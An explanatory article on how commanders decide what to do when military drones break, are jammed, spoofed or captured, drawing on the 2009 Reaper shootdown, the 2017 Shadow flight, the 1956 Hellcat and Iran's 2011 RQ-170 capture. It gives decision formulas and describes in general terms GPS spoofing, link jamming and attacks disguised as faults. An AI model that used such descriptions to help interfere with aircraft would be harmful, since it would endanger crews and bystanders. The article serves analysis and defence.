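# Commanders' decisions when a military robot is compromised, leaks secrets or must be cut off

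## The choices a commander has when a military robot fails

A military robot is an uncrewed vehicle or an automated weapon that works on land, at sea or in the air. A person may control it remotely, or it may act on its own for part or all of a mission. Armed forces use these machines to scout, clear roadside bombs, guard perimeters and attack, largely because nobody on their own side dies when a robot is lost. Robots break or lose radio contact, and occasionally the enemy captures one or breaks into its computer. The operator controls or supervises the robot, but the commander decides whether and how to use it, and what to do when it fails.

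In an invented case, an armed drone is circling forty kilometres beyond the front line when its video freezes. The operator orders it home and gets no acknowledgement. Friendly radar shows it starting a slow turn to the east, towards enemy territory. The cause could be a burnt-out transmitter combined with a faulty autopilot, an enemy jammer drowning out the radio signal, or somebody else at the controls. The drone carries two missiles, its unit's encryption keys and an hour of recorded video that shows where the unit is. In about ten minutes it will be out of range of any friendly weapon that could bring it down, and nobody on the commander's staff will know by then which explanation is right.

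### Levels of autonomy, and what the link carries

What a commander can still do when a robot fails depends on how much the robot does without a person. Under remote control, a human pilot steers the robot, looks through its camera and fires its weapon. Under supervised autonomy, the robot finds and attacks targets itself while an operator watches and can step in. Under full autonomy, the robot needs no human action after it is switched on. The Pentagon defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets with no further action by an operator, and the definition includes systems that an operator supervises (DefenseScoop, 2023).

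The Pentagon also has a "semi-autonomous" class for weapons that may attack only the targets or target groups an operator has selected. Just Security's 2026 analysis *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* matches this class roughly to what academics call a human "in the loop", and supervised autonomy to a human "on the loop".

Such labels describe how a weapon is ordered to be used as much as what its hardware can do. According to Just Security, the American company Anduril's Altius drones can run a whole mission with an operator only supervising, but Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still makes the final decision on each target. The maker of the Turkish Kargu-2 drone says that a human operator carries out its strikes. However, a 2021 United Nations report on Libya described attacks with no data connection between operator and drone,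 and some analysts concluded that the weapon had been fully autonomous there, which the maker disputes.

A robot's level of autonomy can even change in mid-flight. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes drones that take over their own final approach when the connection to the operator fails, so that jamming does not save the target. Ukrainian firms already sell modules for this. If the commander's silent drone is built this way, losing the link or deliberately cutting it may start an attack that no human controls.

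US policy does not require a human in the loop (Horowitz, *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, 2025). In targeting doctrine revised in April 2026, the Pentagon anticipates AI starting actions while humans monitor, according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story carried by NDTV. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg, however, that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. Just Security found no report of the United States deploying a fully autonomous offensive weapon. The public record of failures is therefore mostly about remotely piloted and automated machines.

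The link is the radio, satellite or cable connection between robot and operator. The operator uses it to send steering commands or waypoints, permission to fire, orders to break off or return and, on some robots, an order to wipe the memory. The robot uses it to send back telemetry (position, speed, fuel, fault messages) and data from its cameras and other sensors. Wilson and Donnelly note in *Artificial Intelligence, Drones and Cyber Warfare* (2026) that remotely piloted drones have always relied on continuous telemetry and data links. Either direction can fail without the other. In the invented case, the drone may have received the recall order and be unable to acknowledge it, or it may have received nothing. A robot that no longer receives its operator's commands, for whatever reason, is in a state called lost link and does whatever its programmers specified for that event. Satellite navigation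 uses a separate signal, so a drone can obey every order and still be miles from where its instruments place it.

### Broken, jammed or compromised

A broken robot has a fault that the enemy did not cause, and it needs repair. A jammed robot still works, but an enemy transmitter is drowning out a signal it needs. It usually recovers when it leaves the area or the jammer stops, so the commander can move it or wait. A compromised robot is one that the enemy influences or controls, or whose data the enemy can read. Spoofing compromises a robot by replacing a true signal with a false one. For example, a drone that follows counterfeit GPS signals flies where the enemy wants it to. A compromised robot may help the enemy more the longer it stays in use.

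*Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (2018), a survey of civil drones, sorts security problems into confidentiality, integrity and availability, which for a military robot roughly correspond to leaks, takeovers and jamming. Leaks are the hardest to notice because they can happen without changing anything on the operator's screen. *A Survey of Security in UAVs and FANETs* (2023) distinguishes attackers who feed a drone false data from those who capture its data without disturbing the drone.

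Attacks that disturb the robot often look like accidental faults. *Unfolding Challenges in Securing and Regulating Unmanned Air Vehicles* (2025) lists attacks with their effects, and for several of them, including hardware tampered with in the supply chain, the effect given is only "system malfunction" or "sensor malfunction". According to *Electronic Warfare Cyberattacks, Countermeasures and Modern Defensive Strategies of UAV Avionics* (2025), unusual changes in signal strength might indicate jamming or spoofing, and missing telemetry packets may indicate eavesdropping or a deliberate attempt to block service. But a failing antenna also changes the signal strength. The Pentagon's first directive on autonomous weapons, from November 2012, listed malfunctions, degraded communications and enemy cyber attacks together as causes of "failure", the Federation of American Scientists reported at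 the time.

Slow attacks are harder to detect than abrupt ones. Many detectors compare a sensor's reading with the value predicted from the drone's motion, and raise an alarm when the two disagree. *Stability-Drift Early Warning for Cyber-Physical Systems Under Degradation Attacks* (2025) explains that an abrupt false reading triggers such a detector quickly. If the attacker shifts the reading gradually, the disagreement stays small, and the detector raises no alarm until the accumulated error is large enough to affect the drone's estimate of its position and movement.

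Military planners have long been warned of these risks. In *Autonomous Military Robotics*, a report for the US Navy's Office of Naval Research, Lin, Bekey and Abney (2008) listed "capturing and hacking of military robots that are then unleashed against us" as a concern. They asked how easily an enemy could reprogram a captured robot, and noted that an enemy may trap a robot and recover it intact, while tanks and aircraft are usually heavily damaged before capture. In *Robots in War*, Lin, Bekey and Abney (2009) described an incident whose cause was never made clear publicly. In April 2008, news reports said the US had grounded several TALON SWORDS units, ground robots armed with machine guns, in Iraq. Early accounts claimed the robots had trained their guns on friendly soldiers without a command. Later accounts denied this and admitted only to malfunctions during development and testing.

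Since then, software has taken over more of the work, and the weak points have shifted to the software. Wilson and Donnelly's list for current drones includes false sensor signals, corrupted training data and visual patterns made to fool the recognition software. Any of these can make a robot attack the wrong target even when its link and hardware are working properly.

### Three decisions that get in each other's way

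A commander whose drone has gone silent has three decisions to make. The first is whether to keep using the drone or exclude it, which can mean grounding it, switching it off, ignoring the data it sends or destroying it. The second is how much to give up to protect the secrets on board, which are the cryptographic keys, recordings, software and sensors. The third is whether to keep the link open or cut it.

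None of these problems would be very hard alone, but solving one tends to make another worse. Cutting the link stops a leak that runs through it and shuts out a hijacker who depends on it, but the commander can then no longer recall the robot, abort its attack or follow it by telemetry. If the hijacker has a separate transmitter, the commander may be the only one cut off. Destroying the drone keeps its cryptographic keys from the enemy, provided the wreckage burns or falls where the enemy can't recover it. But it also destroys most of the evidence about what went wrong, which the commander would need if a second drone later behaved the same way.

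The order of steps also matters, because remote erasure (deleting keys, software or data before the enemy can read them) generally needs a working link. A commander who cuts the link first can usually no longer erase anything. Erasing the keys first may in effect cut the link, because a robot without its keys can no longer check that an order comes from its own side.

| Measure | Needs a working link? | What it protects | What the commander gives up or risks |
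|---|---|---|---|
| Keep using the robot | Yes, unless it works alone | Its service | Secrets, and perhaps lives, if the enemy controls or reads it |
| Order it home | Yes | The robot and its secrets | Its service for now; the order may not arrive |
| Ignore its data | No | Decisions that other units would base on the data | A source of information; the robot itself stays loose |
| Erase it remotely | Yes | Keys, software, recordings | Often the ability to command it afterwards |
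| Cut the link | No | Whatever the enemy was reading or sending through it | Recall, abort, telemetry |
| Shoot it down | No | Its secrets, and people in its path | The robot, the evidence, the safety of anyone underneath |

Built-in remedies have drawbacks. Lin and colleagues considered a "kill switch" that shuts a robot off automatically, but warned that the enemy could exploit it. They also found that designers must balance protecting the robot from capture against protecting bystanders, because a robot that readily fires in self-defence is harder to capture but more likely to shoot a bystander by mistake.

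### How much suspicion is enough

For the choice between keeping and excluding, a little arithmetic shows how suspicious a commander ought to be before acting. Let p be the probability that the robot is compromised. Let L be the net loss from keeping a compromised robot, meaning how much worse off the force is than if it had excluded the machine. Let V be the net loss from excluding a sound one, which is mostly the service it would have given. On average, keeping the robot then costs pL and excluding it costs (1 − p)V. Exclusion is the better bet when

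pL > (1 − p)V, which is the same as p > V/(V + L).

If the two losses are equal, the threshold is one half. If L is ten times V, it drops to 1/11, or about 9.1%, and if L is a hundred times V, it is just under 1%. A commander can therefore be right to exclude a robot that is very probably fine.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 of 20,000 robots are compromised. An alarm goes off on 95% of the compromised robots and, falsely, on 5% of the 19,900 sound ones. That gives 95 true alarms and 995 false ones, so only about 8.7% of the alarms come from a compromised robot. If L is ten times V, this is just below the 9.1% threshold, and the commander should keep a robot that sets off the alarm.

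Suppose a second, independent alarm of the same quality also goes off on the robot. That alarm would flag about 90 of the 95 compromised robots and about 50 of the 995 sound ones, so p would be about 64%, far above the threshold. Excluding the robot would be the better choice even if L were no bigger than V.

The verdict after a single alarm reverses if the rate is one robot in 190 instead of one in 200, and no commander in the field will know the rate that exactly. The verdict after two alarms is much less sensitive to the rate, but it depends on the detectors being independent. Two detectors that read the same antenna will both go off when the antenna fails, in which case the second alarm adds no information and p stays at 8.7%.

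An alarm's silence can also mislead a commander. In the example, silence lowers p from 0.5% to about 0.03%. But if the enemy uses slow drift and the alarm catches only a tenth of such attacks, silence lowers p only to 0.47%.

### What the rule leaves out

Here p is only the chance that the robot is compromised, but a robot that is merely broken can be just as deadly. Lin and colleagues recount that in October 2007 a semi-autonomous cannon of the South African army malfunctioned, killing nine of the army's own soldiers and wounding 14. If p instead stands for the chance that the robot is dangerous for any reason, the commander can decide on exclusion without a diagnosis. The commander still needs a diagnosis to decide what to do about the link and the secrets, since cutting the link does nothing for a drone with a broken rudder.

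Time is harder to fit into the rule, which compares two options at a single moment. A real commander can also wait for more evidence, though the harm from waiting may grow by the minute. With the silent drone, a second alarm would be very useful in the first ten minutes but almost useless after that, because no friendly weapon could then reach the drone.

The rule also treats the alarm rates as fixed, but an enemy can change them. Someone who learns what sets off the alarm can trigger it on uncompromised robots so that the commander excludes them. If this raises the false-alarm rate in the example from 5% to 50%, an alarm brings p only to about 0.9%, and a commander who calculates correctly will ignore it. That helps an enemy who has actually compromised a few robots. An enemy can also trigger automatic responses deliberately. *Cyber-Physical Attacks on UAS Networks* (2017) points out that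 if a drone hovers whenever communications drop, an enemy can jam the link to hold it in place and then shoot it or collect it. If the drone destroys itself when its sensors indicate capture, an enemy can make it do so mid-mission by causing false sensor readings.

The calculation omits civilian deaths unless someone adds them. An armed robot that fails over a town may kill residents if the commander keeps it flying, and its wreckage may kill them if the commander shoots it down. One could add a figure for these deaths to both L and V, but that figure would largely determine the answer, and the calculation provides no way to choose it. The laws of war also limit which losses a commander may trade for others, which is a separate matter from who is held responsible for the choice.

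## Shooting down a runaway drone: Afghanistan, 2009

Early on 13 September 2009, an American crew lost control of an armed MQ-9 Reaper drone over northern Afghanistan, and it flew on towards Tajikistan. The Reaper is a large propeller-driven aircraft that crews in the United States fly by satellite. An Air Force fighter hit the drone with a missile, and it crashed into a mountainside. The incident closely resembles the invented case of the silent drone, including the Air Force's decision to act without knowing what had gone wrong.

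### How the Air Force came to fire

The first official account, U.S. Air Forces Central's *Reaper Crashes in Afghanistan* (2009), is a few sentences long. According to it, the drone crashed at about 5:30 a.m. Kabul time, and the military acted because the drone's course would have taken it out of Afghan airspace. In *USAF Shoots Down Out-of-Control Reaper Over Northern Afghanistan*, Harwood explained that the crew had lost "positive control", meaning they could neither connect to the aircraft nor send it commands. After every attempt to reconnect failed, an F-15E fighter fired one Sidewinder air-to-air missile at the drone. Captain Frank Hartnett, an Air Force spokesman, told Harwood that no Reaper had crashed from loss of control before, and he refused to speculate about the cause.

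More came out a year later, when WikiLeaks published Pentagon documents and the New York Times reported on them. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-15E Helped Bring Down Errant MQ-9* (2010) summarises that report. The missile destroyed the Reaper's engine, and the drone's controller, who had regained control "at the last minute", deliberately steered it into a remote mountainside in Afghanistan. The summary doesn't make clear whether the controller regained control just before or just after the missile hit. Before the hit, the crew might have been able to turn the Reaper round and save it, but afterwards it was gliding without an engine and they could only choose where it crashed.

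Hartnett told Smithsonian magazine, in *Robot airplane goes AWOL, gets shot down*, that the order to fire came only after the crew had tried everything to regain control. He did not say who gave the order. American joint doctrine normally gives the authority to fire on aircraft in a war zone to an area air defence commander, who can delegate it. The published accounts do not show whether that commander made this decision.

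Whoever made the decision had three options left. The crew could keep trying to reconnect, the Air Force could let the Reaper go and warn the Tajik government, or the fighter could shoot it down on the Afghan side. Choosing among these didn't require knowing why the drone had stopped responding. A drone that can't be controlled is of little use whatever the cause, so V, the loss from excluding it, was mostly the price of the aircraft multiplied by the chance that the crew would have got it back. Harwood gives $53.3 million for a set of four Reapers with sensors, or about $13 million each. The risk of letting it fly on was that an armed American aircraft would enter a country outside the war, where it might crash on somebody or leave its equipment for others to study.

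### How long to wait

The harder part was timing. Suppose the fighter is already alongside and the commander can fire now or wait one more minute. Let q be the chance that the link returns in that minute, which would save an aircraft worth A. Let m be the chance that the fighter loses its last opportunity to shoot in that minute, after which the drone does harm H. Waiting is the better bet when

qA > mH.

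Far from the border, m is close to zero, so waiting makes sense even if the link probably won't come back. Near the border, m rises towards one, and only a very good chance of reconnecting would justify waiting another minute. The right time to fire is therefore late, which fits the magazine's description of shooting down the Reaper as a last resort.

The fighter can't start too late, though, because missiles miss. With invented numbers, if each pass has an 80% chance of bringing the drone down, three passes have a 99.2% chance. If a pass takes two minutes and the drone covers five kilometres a minute, the fighter has to start thirty kilometres before the border to fit in all three. This calculation assumes that one miss doesn't make another more likely. But if the first missile misses because the drone's small engine gives off too little heat for it to follow, the second will probably miss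 for the same reason.

### What a drone does when its link fails

The accounts of the 2009 incident do not explain why the Reaper failed to turn round by itself. Military drones carry a programmed lost-link procedure, but there is no common standard. George Mason University's *UAS Loss of Link Procedure Evaluation Methodology* (2012) found that manufacturers and operators used different procedures, which made it harder for air traffic controllers to predict what a drone would do. A typical procedure uses some of the following steps, any of which can be wrong in combat.

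1. The autopilot waits for a set time in case the signal returns. If the wait is too short, a few seconds of jamming are enough to send the drone home. If it is too long, the drone may cross a border before it reacts.
2. The drone climbs, because height clears the terrain and usually improves the radio path. Height also exposes it to enemy radar and takes it into altitudes that other aircraft are using.
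3. It flies home along a stored route. Since take-off, friendly artillery may have started firing across that route, or enemy air defences may have moved under it. Anyone watching the drone can follow it to its base, and if the enemy is spoofing satellite navigation, it may not reach its base at all.
4. It circles at a set point while the operators try to reconnect. This burns fuel and, like hovering, lets an enemy hold the drone in place by jamming.
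5. Some drones continue the mission instead. That may be harmless for a camera drone, but an armed one may arrive after civilians have replaced the soldiers it was sent to attack, and nobody can call it off.
6. If the link stays dead or fuel runs low, the drone ends the flight by landing, opening a parachute or diving into the ground at a stored location. People may have moved there since the planners chose it, or the enemy may have.

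The procedure also has to be stored on the drone before the link fails. In a 2017 accident that the U.S. Department of Defense investigated, an MQ-9 pilot updated the starting point of the "emergency mission", the drone's fallback plan, and tried to send it to the aircraft. During the final approach, the ground station then lost the drone's signal because another MQ-9 on the ground was transmitting at high power, and the drone hit terrain.

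Regaining a lost link can also cause a crash. A U.S. Air Force accident report describes an MQ-9 that had just touched down when the ground station lost its uplink. The autopilot applied full power and took off again, as designed. Six seconds after lift-off, the link returned and control passed automatically to the pilot, whose throttle lever was still at idle from the landing. The drone stalled and crashed. Nobody had made sure that the pilot's controls matched what the aircraft was doing when the link returned.

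A procedure doesn't help if the aircraft can't fly it. In June 2015 a Predator, the Reaper's smaller relative, lost fuel pressure and caught fire. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Aircraft Accident Investigation*, the satellite link failed about four minutes later and the drone began an uncontrolled descent. Someone who knew only that the link had failed would have had no reason to suspect an engine fire.

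### Is a silent drone an accident or an attack?

The record suggests that an accident is the more likely explanation. More than 400 large US military drones crashed in major accidents between 2001 and 2014, from causes that included mechanical breakdown, human error and bad weather, according to a Washington Post investigation carried in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *War zones* (2014). Some interference came from the crews' own side, as in the 2017 crash and another in Kuwait in September 2020. In Kuwait, a drone rolling down the runway lost its uplink and swerved because a crew from another unit had tried to launch a second MQ-9 on the same frequency, according to Air Combat Command's *MQ-9A Accident Investigation Report Released*. Crews still lose contact for technical reasons, as happened near Maldo Island in Korea in November 2025, according to Militarnyi's *Unknown UAV Crashes in Afghanistan,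 Likely MQ-9 Reaper* (2026).

Commanders should be careful about applying this record to other wars. The Taliban had little ability to jam or take over a Reaper, while the Russian and Ukrainian armies jam drones every day. In some cases, investigators also never learned why contact was lost. When a Predator disappeared on 4 September 2017, the U.S. Air Force established only that the link had failed and the crew could not restore it, "for unknown reasons". The Air Force investigation of another Predator, lost over Afghanistan, found no wreckage and could not determine the cause. That aircraft's main navigation system had failed, but it was flying normally on the backup when contact ended.

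When a drone loses contact without explanation, commanders also don't know whether it is still flying. In April 2009 a Predator carrying a Hellfire missile lost contact and did not return. Searchers reached the wreck only the next day, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force officials release MQ-1 accident report* (2009). Another Predator lost contact that May. Air Combat Command's *Officials release MQ-1B Predator accident report* (2009) states that it "presumably crashed", although no crash site had been found. That guess was reasonable, but the US Army made a similar one in 2017 and was badly wrong.

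### From Arizona to Colorado, 2017

On 31 January 2017, soldiers at Fort Huachuca in southern Arizona launched a Shadow, a 450-pound reconnaissance drone, on a training flight. DSIAC's *Shadow RQ-7 Drone Goes AWOL, Ends up Crashing into Tree* (2017), an article on a Defense Department information site, puts the launch at 17:16 and says that the ground station lost contact almost immediately. One of the fallbacks in the drone's software was to return to the launch site, but according to The Register's *US military drone goes AWOL, ends up crashing into tree* (2017), it turned sharply right, flew into New Mexico and then headed north.

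The soldiers searched near the base and found nothing. According to Army Times' *Army drone that vanished on Arizona flight found in Colorado*, the Army concluded that the drone had probably crashed and disintegrated in the area. On 9 February a hiker found the drone, missing a wing, in a tree near Evergreen, west of Denver. It had travelled 623 miles. A Civil Air Patrol radar team traced the first 500 miles but lost the track in the mountains on Colorado's southern border. The drone must have crossed those mountains at more than 12,000 feet.

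Fortune (2017) gives the Shadow's normal range as 77 miles, and CBS News' *Missing Army Drone From Arizona Found In Colorado* gives 134. A search based on either figure would have covered too small an area. CBS News also reports that the drone can stay up for nine hours, which is enough for the whole trip to Colorado at an average of only 69 miles an hour. The published range is probably the distance over which a ground station can control the drone, so it no longer limits how far the drone can fly once the link has failed. A commander should instead estimate that distance from the drone's fuel and speed.

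The Army never had to decide whether to shoot, because it believed the drone was already on the ground. In fact, the drone flew uncontrolled for several hours, mostly in the dark, through airspace that other planes use. It damaged a tree but could have hit an airliner, and the Army had no basis for warning anyone. In 2009, by contrast, the Air Force knew the Reaper's position and heading, which it needed to send a fighter after it.

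### Computing a better procedure

In *Optimal Lost-Link Policies for Unmanned Aircraft*, Kim, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2015) set out to calculate the best procedure. They wanted a policy, a rule that specifies the drone's best action in every situation. In their scenario, a drone is watching a wildfire, with crewed aircraft working nearby, when its link fails. The drone earns a reward for as long as it continues its surveillance, but every extra minute brings some risk of a malfunction or a collision with a crewed aircraft.

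They then allowed for the link to come back, which means a drone may regain its pilot if it keeps flying instead of ending its flight. Their pilot is "boundedly rational", which in models of this kind generally means someone who tends to pick the better action but sometimes picks a worse one. The MQ-9 that crashed with its throttle at idle shows why such mistakes matter. Allowing for them would lower q in the waiting rule above. If the link has a 10% chance of returning in the next minute and the crew mishandles one handover in five, the chance of saving the aircraft is 8%.

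To find the best policy, Kim and colleagues used Monte Carlo simulation, which meant simulating many random flights and comparing the average results. Collisions are rare, so most simulated flights provide no information about them. The researchers therefore used multilevel splitting, in which the program copies the flights that come close to a collision and continues each copy separately. This made their estimates converge 25% faster.

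The method would be useful to an air force, but an enemy, unlike a wildfire, can react to the drone's policy. An enemy with a jammer can also decide when the link fails and returns. If the best policy is to circle for ten minutes and then go home, an enemy who has watched a few drones do it knows where to aim and for how long. A wartime version of the model would have to include an opponent who learns the policy. The best policy might then be to vary the procedure from flight to flight, which would make the drones even harder for friendly air traffic controllers to predict.

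### 208 rockets over California

Smithsonian magazine described the Reaper as the first errant drone that a human pilot had to shoot down. American pilots had tried to shoot one down at least once before. On 16 August 1956 the Navy launched a Hellcat, a Second World War fighter converted to fly by radio control, from Point Mugu on the California coast. It was meant to be a target for a missile test over the ocean, but it stopped responding and turned towards Los Angeles. According to the Los Angeles Times' "Battle of Palmdale", either the transmitter on the ground or the receiver in the aircraft may have failed.

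The fullest account is *The Battle of Palmdale*, an article Pageant magazine published in 1957, the year after the incident. A Navy pilot was escorting the drone, a Hellcat, in an armed plane in case of such an emergency. He had instructions to fire only over water, and his plane was barely faster than the drone. He fired 200 rounds and missed. The Navy called the Air Force, which sent up two F-89D Scorpion jets, each with 104 unguided rockets.

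The Scorpions' radar aiming system did not work against a target as slow as the Hellcat, and these jets had no optical sights, so the pilots had to aim by eye. By the time they were ready, the wind had carried the drone towards nearly empty country. They circled and asked the Navy what to do. If the drone kept going east, it would probably crash without hurting anyone. But it might turn back towards the city, and the land below looked safe to fire over. The Air Force later said that people in the air and on the ground made the decision together, which makes it hard to say who was responsible.

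Each pilot made ten passes and broke off seven of them, some because of possible danger below. Together they fired all 208 rockets. One pilot claimed a hit and the other a possible hit, but the Hellcat flew on until it ran out of fuel, nearly two and a half hours after take-off. It cut some power lines and crashed in the desert east of Palmdale.

The land below was less empty than it had looked, and it was mostly luck that nobody was injured. Fragments burst a tyre and shattered the windshield of a car with a mother and son inside. In Palmdale, shrapnel came through the front window of a house where a woman was with her six-year-old, went through a wall and landed in a cupboard. Rockets started fires along a 25-mile stretch, some near a munitions and rocket fuel factory. Pageant gives the burnt area as 435 acres, a figure from the Los Angeles Fire Department. A later article on Military.com,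 also called *The Battle of Palmdale*, lists three fires that add up to 600 acres. Searchers had found only 13 rockets by nightfall and 28 a day later, according to Santa Clarita Valley History In Pictures, so sheriffs told parents to keep their children indoors.

### When the shot is more dangerous than the drone

Let F be the number of casualties to expect if the drone flies on until it comes down by itself, and S the number if its wreck falls where the interceptor would bring it down. Let k be the chance that the attempt succeeds, and R the casualties to expect from the weapons themselves, mainly the ones that miss. Letting the drone fly costs F. Shooting costs kS + (1 − k)F + R, because a drone that survives the attempt flies on as before. Shooting is safer when

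k(F − S) > R.

Suppose the drone in 1956 could be expected to cause one casualty if left alone and none if shot down over the desert. Even with a 50% chance of success, shooting would have been safer only if each of the 208 rockets had less than a 1 in 416 chance of causing a casualty. The 50% figure is optimistic because the pilots had no sights. They also had reason to doubt their chances before the first pass, when they discovered that their radar was useless against such a slow target. Given what they knew then, letting the Hellcat run out of fuel was the better choice unless it turned back.

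The best argument for what they did is that the drone might have turned back. According to the Los Angeles Times, they fired their first salvos just after it had turned towards the city. Waiting until it was over Los Angeles would have made F much larger, but it would also have increased R, since the rockets would have fallen on the city. A drone is safest to shoot down over empty land, which is also where leaving it alone looks most reasonable. So the commander has to decide while the danger is still a forecast, and whether acting on that forecast is justified depends largely on the weapon's accuracy.

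The Reaper case passes this test more easily. R was small and k fairly high with one guided missile, and S was close to zero over a mountainside. F may also have been small if the land across the border was as empty, although the missiles on board would have made any crash worse. The Air Force had a modest case for shooting based on casualties alone. But Hartnett said the drone was shot down because it was about to leave Afghan airspace, which the formula does not take into account.

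## Keeping a lost drone's secrets: Iran 2011, the Black Sea 2023 and Ukraine 2024

The Reaper that the Air Force shot down in 2009 crashed in a country where many American troops were stationed, so the published accounts hardly mention the secrets on board. In three later cases, a drone came down where an opponent could reach it, and the secrets became the main concern. An erase command can remove a drone's data in seconds, but it does not alter the wing's shape, the coating or the antennas.

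### Iran, December 2011: three options and no strike

The RQ-170 Sentinel is a stealth reconnaissance drone, a flying wing made by Lockheed Martin. On 29 November 2011 operators lost contact with a Sentinel flying for the CIA and could not restore the link. According to Government Executive's *Officials* (2011), the Air Force unit that flew the Sentinels immediately alerted the National Military Command Center in Washington, and the military diverted other intelligence assets to the search. In early December Iran announced it had the drone. On 8 December Iranian state television showed it largely intact, with a dent in the left wing.

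For a short time the Americans seemed to know more than the Iranians did. A US official quoted in Fox News' *U.S. considered sending commandos to get drone downed in Iran* claimed that Washington knew at once that the drone had gone down in eastern Iran, and at first did not think Iran had noticed. Officials used that time to consider three options, which Defense One's *US weighed 3 options for destroying downed RQ-170* (2011) summarises from a Wall Street Journal report:

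1. Commandos based in Afghanistan, working with allied agents inside Iran, would go in and bring the wreck back.
2. A team would go in and blow it up.
3. Aircraft would bomb it, with nobody on the ground.

The United States did none of these. The official told Fox News that "no one warmed up" to recovering or destroying the drone, because Iran might discover the operation and call it an act of war. Government Executive gives a different reason, that Iranian troops found the crash site first. Both could be true. A raid was risky even before the troops arrived, and after that any raid or strike would probably have killed some of them.

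Former vice president Dick Cheney thought this was a mistake. ABC News' *Cheney Blasts Obama for Failure to Act on Downed U.S. Drone* (2011) reports that he accepted a recovery would have been difficult but said President Obama should have had the drone bombed immediately. His argument depends on speed, because a strike made sense only before the Iranians arrived. Even then, a war would have harmed the United States far more than losing the secrets. If it would have done a thousand times as much harm, a chance of war above one in a thousand was enough to make the strike unwise, even if it destroyed every secret on board. Nobody could estimate that chance precisely, but it is hard to argue that bombing Iran carried less than a one-in-a-thousand risk of war.

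The decision was also made well above the level of the drone's commander. Government Executive reports that Obama received a briefing. He eventually asked Iran to return the drone, and Iran refused.

### Takeover or malfunction?

Iran claimed that its electronic warfare specialists had captured the drone in flight. An unnamed Iranian engineer, who said he was working on the aircraft, described the method in The Christian Science Monitor's *Iran hijacked US drone, says Iranian engineer*. By his account, the specialists jammed the link, which left the drone on autopilot. They then fed it false GPS signals, so that it landed in Iran while its instruments showed it at its home base in Afghanistan. This method did not require breaking into the encrypted control link.

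Parts of this story fit other evidence. Dawn reported that the RQ-170 had a lost-link procedure that sent it back to its base. Spoofing could have diverted it on the way. The drone was also in remarkably good condition for an aircraft that had supposedly come down out of control from high altitude. The engineer said its underside, which Iran covered with banners when it displayed the drone, was damaged because the landing site and the home base differed in altitude by a few metres. But any belly landing would cause similar damage, so this detail does not favour either account.

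US officials blamed a malfunction. Fox News' *US data in Iranian hands after downed drone* reports that a ten-week CIA review found that one of the drone's three main data streams had probably begun sending the operator wrong information. The reviewers asked whether the operator had then landed the drone by mistake, which would explain why it was intact even if Iran had not interfered. A congressional official familiar with the review ruled out Iranian interference and jamming. SecurityWeek reports that General Norton Schwartz, then head of the Air Force, told Reuters that the service had looked into a combination of pilot error and technical faults.

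The evidence for the American account is incomplete, though, because the reviewers never reproduced the fault and didn't have the aircraft to examine. Wrong data on the operator's screen is also roughly what a successful attack might produce. As Government Executive pointed out, officials said they had no evidence of hacking, but it was not clear how they would have known.

One problem with the Iranian account is the size of the position error it requires. For the trick to work, the false position had to differ from the true one by the whole distance between the landing site and the home base, about 800 kilometres if the base was Kandahar, as Iran's later statements implied. Military aircraft also carry inertial navigation, which calculates position from the aircraft's own accelerations, without any outside signal. Some American engineers argued that the RQ-170 relied mainly on this system.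 A good inertial system drifts by a kilometre or two per hour. If the Iranians built up the 800-kilometre error over four hours, the GPS position would have moved away from the inertial position at 200 kilometres an hour, at least a hundred times the normal drift.

A slow attack can evade a detector, but this one would have been very fast. It could have succeeded only if the drone's software gave GPS priority and didn't check it properly against the inertial system, which is possible. A former US Navy electronic warfare specialist told The Christian Science Monitor that even combat-grade GPS was very susceptible to manipulation. Other American experts cited in the newspaper's *Did Iran hijack the beast?* doubted that Iran had the skill but did not call any of the steps impossible.

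On the public evidence, a malfunction looks more likely than an Iranian takeover, mainly because a takeover would have required Iran to succeed at more steps. However, both governments had obvious reasons to give the accounts they did. Ynet's *Iran's 'mini B-2'* states that Western intelligence also accepts that Iran took control of the drone, but it names no agency, and the claim contradicts what American officials have said.

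The risk to the other Sentinels depended on the cause of the loss. A working spoofing method would threaten every drone that flew over Iran, whereas a fault would affect only the one aircraft unless the whole type shared it. Defense Secretary Leon Panetta said on 13 December, two weeks after the loss, that the flights would "absolutely" continue, The Christian Science Monitor reported. The CIA's ten-week review had barely started by then.

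### What Iran got out of the drone

The RQ-170 carried safeguards that did not depend on an operator. Government Executive reported that several of its software packages would corrupt themselves if the communications equipment did not receive the right queries at certain points. Fox News reported that the drone was also programmed to dump the intelligence it had collected if it malfunctioned, but the reviewers suspected that the faulty data stream had prevented this. If so, the fault that brought the drone down also disabled a safeguard meant to protect its data. US officials did not know which software packages had survived.

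Iran claimed to have recovered all of the drone's data. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Iran says it has taken data from U.S. drone* (2012) reports that Iran announced in April 2012 that it had extracted data and was building a copy of the drone, and notes that Tehran was known to exaggerate. In February 2013 Iran released video that it attributed to the drone, including a landing at Kandahar. If the video was genuine, at least one recording had survived in readable form, but that would not show that Iran had read the rest of the data, some of which may have been better protected.

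Government Executive reported that American officials worried more about the software than about the stealth features. They feared that China would help Iran get into the software and learn how its encryption worked. The United States could change its codes, but other intelligence systems still in use might share the same underlying logic.

The copies are easier to check than the data. In May 2014 Iran displayed a lookalike beside the original, and people familiar with the RQ-170 dismissed it as a model that could not fly. Iran claimed a successful test flight that November. Janes' *Iran unveils new version of armed stealth UAV* distinguishes two kinds of later aircraft: a copy called the Simorgh, or Shahed-171, and simplified, supposedly armed versions called Saegheh. Iran showed one Saegheh with four missiles under its body. Carrying them there would make the aircraft much easier to see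 on radar, which would remove much of the benefit of copying the RQ-170's shape.

Better evidence comes from governments that have no reason to exaggerate Iranian engineers' skill. When the US Treasury Department (2022) sanctioned the Iranian company Paravar Pars, it said the firm had helped develop and produce the Shahed-171. It also said Iran's Revolutionary Guards had given the firm American and Israeli drones to take apart and copy, though it did not name the RQ-170 among them.

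Israel shot down one of these aircraft in February 2018, after it flew in from Syria. An Israeli general called it a copy of the RQ-170 and identified it as a Shahed-171, according to C4ISRNET's *Israel Air Force says seized Iranian drone is a knockoff*. Tal Inbar, an Israeli drone analyst, was less sure of the model because the video did not show the trail of hot air that a jet engine leaves. Ynet identifies the drone as a Shahed-141, a smaller relative. Its stealth did not help much, because Israel had tracked it from take-off, through Jordan and into Israeli airspace.

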